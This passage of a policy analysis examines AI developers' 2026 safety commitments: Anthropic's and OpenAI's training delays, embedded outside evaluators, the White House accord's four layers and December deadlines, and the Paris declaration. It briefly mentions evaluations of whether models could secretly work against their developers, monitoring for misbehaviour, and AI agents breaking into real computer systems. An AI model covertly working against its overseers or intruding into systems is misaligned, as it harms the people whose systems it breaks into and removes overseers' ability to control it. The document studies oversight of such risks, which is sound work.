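| July | Employees' letter | Talk | – |
| August | OpenAI pauses some training, Anthropic some tests and training | Sunk cost | None on rivals |
| 12 September | Anthropic promises embedded evaluators | Tied hands, weakly | None |
| 12 September | Altman promises the same | Talk until the agreements of 16 November, then weakly tied hands | None |
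| 12 September | Amodei's plans for industry and global limits | Talk | Rivals and governments must join |
| September | OpenAI pauses training its strongest models | Sunk cost | None on rivals |
| 30 November | Anthropic's six-week delay | Sunk cost | None on rivals |
| 30 November | Anthropic's 14-day wait | Talk, until it delays some research | None on rivals |
| 30 November | Anthropic's proposals for law | Talk, but a statute would tie every developer's hands | Congress must act |
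| 30 November | OpenAI's proposed limits | Talk | Depends on shared standards and better safety methods |

Evaluators constrain a company a little, because removing them does some harm to its reputation and they may publish their reasons for leaving. None of the slowdowns was binding, since each company could resume training whenever it liked, without a penalty or outside approval.

Delays are especially expensive for Anthropic. More than 80% of its third-quarter revenue came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. But starting pretraining late delays a model's release, so most of the loss from the November delay will come in 2027.

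### Could anyone check the delay?

Nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original date for starting pretraining, and outsiders may not know when it starts. Tech Trenches concludes that they cannot audit the delay. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the winter refining them anyway. If so, the delay would have done little to slow it down.

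Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose a false claim, and a third said Anthropic would be sacrificing its reputation for a very small gain. Both are good reasons to think Anthropic did postpone something, but they help less in judging how much it gave up, since a company can honestly delay a project at a convenient time.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated 26 October, five weeks before Amodei's essay of 30 November. In its list of risks, the company disclosed that it had delayed pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to guard against theft of the weights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). This is probably the delay Amodei described in the essay, because the length and the main reason match.

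The earlier disclosure makes the delay more believable, because a company can be sued for false statements to investors. It also makes the announcement less impressive, since Anthropic was publicising a decision it had already made. Weight theft would hurt Anthropic's business as well as the public, so even a company with no interest in safety might have waited a few weeks to protect its most valuable property.

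Some critics found the timing of Amodei's essay suspicious. It came 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after the company had raised $81 billion. But investors could have read about the delay before they bought shares, so Anthropic had not hidden it until after raising the money.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise is weak evidence that investors thought the delay would cost the company nothing, because other factors may have raised the price. The shares had fallen the week before, funds that track a major share index had to buy them that day, and Reuters had reported that Anthropic was planning an announcement about encryption.

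Outside shareholders would struggle to force Anthropic to hurry. A company controlled by Anthropic's founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, can choose most of the directors. This lets Anthropic accept losses that ordinary shareholders might resist, but it also lets the people who promised the delay end it.

### What evaluators can see and publish

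Embedded evaluators could resolve some of these doubts, and Amodei called them the key to verifying any promise about pace. An evaluator inside Anthropic might see whether a training run had started, or whether researchers were using a new model during its 14-day wait. Whether evaluators resolve these doubts depends on their access and on what they may publish.

Anthropic invited METR researchers to review internal data and interview staff. They published an estimate that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and they thought much of the increase came from AI's help. At that rate, a six-week delay gives up about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have a year before, but Anthropic would also need only six weeks to make that much progress.

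OpenAI's agreements of 16 November cover four organisations:

| Evaluator | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and probably the systems that monitor its models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers |
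| Transluce | Part of the same first phase, which concentrates on alignment and safeguards |

Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and plans two reports, so its findings may not appear until the spring of 2027. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its report. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

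These terms are better in one respect than those that troubled EFF at the Global Network Initiative, where companies could withhold documents from their assessors. Readers of Apollo's reports should at least learn where evidence is missing. But OpenAI chose the evaluators and agreed on the scope with each, and an assessor that hopes for another contract has a reason to soften its criticism.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations but argued that the agreements fall short of the employee-like access Altman promised. He noted that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the voluntary White House accord it signed in late September and did not mention Altman's pledge. He hoped that OpenAI intended the first phase to lead to something better.

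In December Mowshowitz made the same complaint about both companies. Even a well-meaning developer has trade secrets to protect, which makes giving an evaluator full access expensive and awkward. This is harder when one evaluator works for several rivals, as METR does, because its staff could learn each company's plans. But that evaluator would also be best placed to compare how fast the companies were going without them having to exchange secrets.

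### Models kept appearing

Customers would hardly have noticed a slowdown. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. By early December, OpenAI's newest frontier model was GPT-6.2 Astra. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) on Freedom Bunker, a partisan site that republishes news and opinion.

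Anthropic's and OpenAI's pauses may still have been real despite these releases. A company can go on selling models it has already trained, and a pause in pretraining takes months to affect which new models reach customers. Google's releases are more awkward for Amodei, because if Google keeps its pace, Anthropic may have to choose between extending its delay and keeping up.

Some industry critics were more skeptical of the proposals than of the delay. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, who argued that regulating frontier developers would let the largest companies write the rules and shut out newcomers. He also objected that Amodei said a lot about controlling AI but didn't address how to control the officials who could switch it off.

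Others thought Anthropic had done too little. Amodei had hoped in September to gain a year or two, and a six-week delay is only about a ninth of a year. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) argued that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower progress. Amodei estimated that America's lead over China was rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so an American slowdown alone could not last long enough.

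Lifland wanted the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it was serious, and then to negotiate. If China refused, America would resume as slowly as it could without losing the lead. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Their disagreement depends largely on whether China would respond to a visible American pause with restraint. A six-week delay by one company is unlikely to settle that question, because outsiders can't check it and the company's rivals are free to continue.

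## The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. The text was short and had no deadlines. When OpenAI signed agreements with outside evaluators seven weeks later, in November, it presented them as part of keeping the promise it had made in the accord. The companies agreed to their first deadlines on 3 December.

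### From a dinner to a signature

The accord began with Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. At a state dinner for China's president the week before, he sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, and they discussed concerns about AI regulation, according to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026). Zuckerberg then spoke to Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, about principles the companies could agree on before they next met Trump. He circulated a draft, and Huang gathered support for it. Two people familiar with the meeting told Politico that Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*).

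Six of the nearly two dozen executives at the White House lunch signed the accord: Zuckerberg, Huang, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Elon Musk of xAI and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft and Amazon had both signed the White House and Seoul pledges. Microsoft also signed a declaration in Paris six weeks after the lunch, so it probably had no general objection to voluntary promises.

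### Four layers in 308 words

The signatories listed four layers of protection:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, especially around cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. They also keep the model from breaking into computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
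4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The auditor assesses whether a company's controls "are operating as intended", and each company decides what it intends. A company with weak controls that worked as designed would pass. California's SB 53 has the same limitation, since it makes developers follow safety frameworks that they write themselves. The accord also names no common auditor or testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*).

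The agreement has no legal force and sets no penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding". Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, notes that the companies "should" adopt the four layers, which is advisory language. But the signatories wrote that each company was "committed to doing this", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A company that ignored the four layers would therefore find it hard to deny that it had made a commitment.

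The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and promised to carry them out "regardless of whether this is required". The 2023 commitments were to lapse once regulations covered the same issues, but this promise has no such condition.

### How Trump came to sign

Trump had been resisting calls for new safety rules. He had called claims about the dangers of AI a "hoax" and said he would do nothing to "stifle" the technology. In mid-September he rebuked Amodei on social media for proposing to slow AI development. The two had a private dinner on 27 September. Two days later Trump signed the accord and told reporters that Amodei "has been fantastic".

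Trump had changed his position less than this suggests. He still wanted AI companies to police themselves, and the accord lets them, but he now also supported outside assessors. His officials had distrusted the likely assessors because many have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good and whose supporters often want AI to slow down. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience".

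Trump also had the November election to consider. Eastland cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which more than 70% of voters preferred candidates who backed stricter limits on AI. The accord let Trump respond before the vote without imposing a rule. Politics may not fully explain the accord, because AI agents had been breaking into real computer systems all summer and the signatories addressed that danger directly.

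Zuckerberg may have had a similar motive. In 2023 the dates gave little support to the theory that companies were making promises to head off a law. The dates fit that theory better in 2026, because the idea for the accord came out of a conversation about regulation and Congress was considering a federal bill. But the theory doesn't explain OpenAI's participation well, because OpenAI had asked Congress for mandatory rules that same month.

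The text was general enough for people who wanted different things to sign it. Trump could treat it as an alternative to regulation, while Amodei, who wanted governments to help slow AI, could treat it as a first step. Such disagreements tend to return when people have to agree on the details.

### The dates set in December

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy on AI. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead it, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*. The group met representatives of the six signatories on 3 December, and the White House then issued a statement with dates, which CNA (2026) reported:

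| Step | Date | How the White House described the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team | 31 December 2026 | The companies "agreed" |
| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | The companies "agreed" |
| Announce a process for introducing internal controls | 31 December 2026 | The companies "agreed" |
| Have minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 | The companies "committed" |
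| Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | Each company "will aim" to |

The first four are promises, but the last is only an aim, so a company whose committee first met in March would not have broken its word. The softer wording may be innocent, since executives can tell their staff what to do by a certain day but have less control over independent directors. Even so, the companies promised least about the directors, who are the only people on the list with the authority to overrule the executives.

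Some of the December steps require little. OpenAI already had agreements with four evaluators, and Anthropic had promised to bring in its own. The deadline will be a better test of the other four companies. Hiring an auditor is also much easier than passing an audit, and the White House statement, as CNA reported it, gives no date for conducting or publishing a first audit.

The auditors will be in place a month before the standards they are supposed to check. Companies could use that month to let them comment on drafts, because a weak standard is easier to challenge before a company adopts it. But newly hired auditors may not want to begin by criticizing a company's drafts. It is unclear whether the six companies will share one set of minimum standards or each write its own.

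The task force must report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Counted from Trump's announcement, that deadline falls on 1 February 2027, the day after the companies' final deadline. The officials could therefore use the companies' performance to decide whether to recommend a law, but they would have almost no time to check it.

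### Signing before the terms are fixed

Suppose the strictness of a safety standard runs from 0 to 10, and six companies would accept standards of up to 9, 8, 6, 5, 3 and 2, provided the others adopted the same one.

If the White House fixes the standard first and then asks for signatures, its best choice is 5, which four companies would sign, for a total strictness of 20. A standard of 6 would attract only three companies, for a total of 18, and a standard of 3 would attract five, for a total of 15.

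If all six sign a general text first and then have to agree on a standard, the most reluctant company can insist on 2, which brings the total to only 12. Each signatory has a second chance to hold back after it has already had the publicity from signing.

But a company may find it harder to reject a standard after signing than before. Suppose the embarrassment of backing out makes each company accept 2 more points of strictness than it otherwise would. The most reluctant company then accepts 4, all six adopt that standard, and the total is 24. In this example, signing first produces a higher total than fixing the terms first as long as the embarrassment adds more than about 1.3 points.

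The case for signing first is stronger if one careless developer could cause an accident that harms everybody. A standard of 2 that covers all six might then be safer than a standard of 5 that covers only four, because the two left out would be those least willing to take precautions.

The accord brought in reluctant companies. Meta had refused to sign the European code and xAI had signed only one of its three chapters, but both signed the accord in Washington. The European drafters took about eight months to go from first draft to final text, while Zuckerberg took about a week. He probably could not have persuaded Meta's rivals so quickly if he had also proposed audit dates and minimum standards.

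Diplomats have long worked in this order, with mixed results. In 1985 governments signed a convention to protect the ozone layer that set no limits on any chemical, and two years later they agreed on limits in the Montreal Protocol. In 1992 they signed a similarly general convention on climate change, and five years later they added targets for rich countries in the Kyoto Protocol. The United States joined the climate convention but never ratified Kyoto. The ozone talks had advantages that the climate talks lacked, including the discovery of the ozone hole and trade restrictions on countries that stayed out. Signing a general text first gave governments a place to negotiate, but they still needed other reasons to accept expensive terms.

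The six companies have some reasons not to back out. Trump signed the accord himself and would probably take a public refusal personally. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which could act against a broken promise, helps lead the task force. The December dates also make failure easier to see, as the Paris deadline did for companies that had signed at Seoul. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that the meeting "adds heft" to the agreement.

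However, the companies know that officials who have praised the accord may accept thin evidence of compliance, such as a newly named team or a one-page plan.

Delay is also a problem when the technology changes quickly. The first deadlines fall 93 days after the signing, and Google released four models in the first 50 of those days. David Robinson, who had recently left a senior role in OpenAI's safety team, said the time between generations of models is "measured in weeks", according to AP's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*. He called the accord "no substitute for hard law".

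The companies could have kept most of the speed and reduced the risk of a weak result by agreeing on a default standard. They could have added one sentence to the general text they signed, saying that a published standard, such as the safety chapter of the European code, would apply from 31 January unless all six agreed on another. The most reluctant company could then no longer have obtained a weak standard by refusing to agree. It would have had to leave the accord openly or persuade the other five. But it might have refused to sign at all, and Zuckerberg, who had rejected the European code, would have been unlikely to draft such a sentence.

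### Permission to meet

The signatories also promised to meet regularly to set safety standards and share good practice. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*, a newsletter from an American research and advocacy group, argues that this promise could be the most important part of the accord. The other promises go little further than what leading developers had already said they would do. But the promise to meet might work as a narrow waiver from competition law, which Amodei had asked the government for so that rivals could discuss safety.

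The accord would give the companies only weak protection against antitrust claims, because a document without legal force cannot change competition law. The Federal Trade Commission is less likely to challenge meetings that its own chairman encourages, but private parties can sue whatever the administration thinks. A private plaintiff has already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google, accusing them of agreeing to reduce the quality of their products and slow their improvement.

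### The Paris declaration

On 9 November, between the signing in Washington and the December meeting, French president Emmanuel Macron held a remote meeting with governments and technology companies. Seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, signed a common text, according to the French presidency's announcement as reported by Libnanews (2026). The developers committed to disclosing known risks and planning ways to shut down their models. Evaluations are to cover malicious use and loss of control, and non-sensitive results will go into a public directory.

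| | White House accord | Paris declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Six, all American | Seven, including the French developer Mistral |
| Governments | The United States | Several, including France, Britain, Japan and Finland |
| Distinctive promise | Board committee and internal checking team | Shutdown mechanisms and a public directory of results |
| Timetable | None at signing, first dates after nine weeks | None in the French announcement |
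| Penalties | None | None in the French announcement |
| New members | No procedure for joining in the text's main terms | Open to further supporters |

The Paris signatories also put off the hard decisions and may find it harder to return to them. In Washington, one government could call six companies to a meeting and announce dates the same day, but several governments would have to agree before the Paris group could set any. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the Paris meeting that countries might choose different ways of monitoring models. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, plans to put AI at the forefront of his country's G20 presidency in 2027, which could give the signatories an occasion to set dates.

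Because the declaration remains open, a company that was not ready in November can join later, after watching how the first seven behave. But it can also wait for the others to settle the details and join only if it likes them. Early members may be tempted to keep the terms easy so that more companies sign, as the Global Network Initiative did when it wanted telecoms companies to join.

The public directory could matter more than any of this, because outsiders could use it to see which developers had submitted evaluations, even before anyone set a deadline. Under the accord, an auditor reports to the company's own board, and the public may learn nothing. The directory's value will depend on who decides which results are sensitive, because a developer that decides alone can leave out embarrassing ones.
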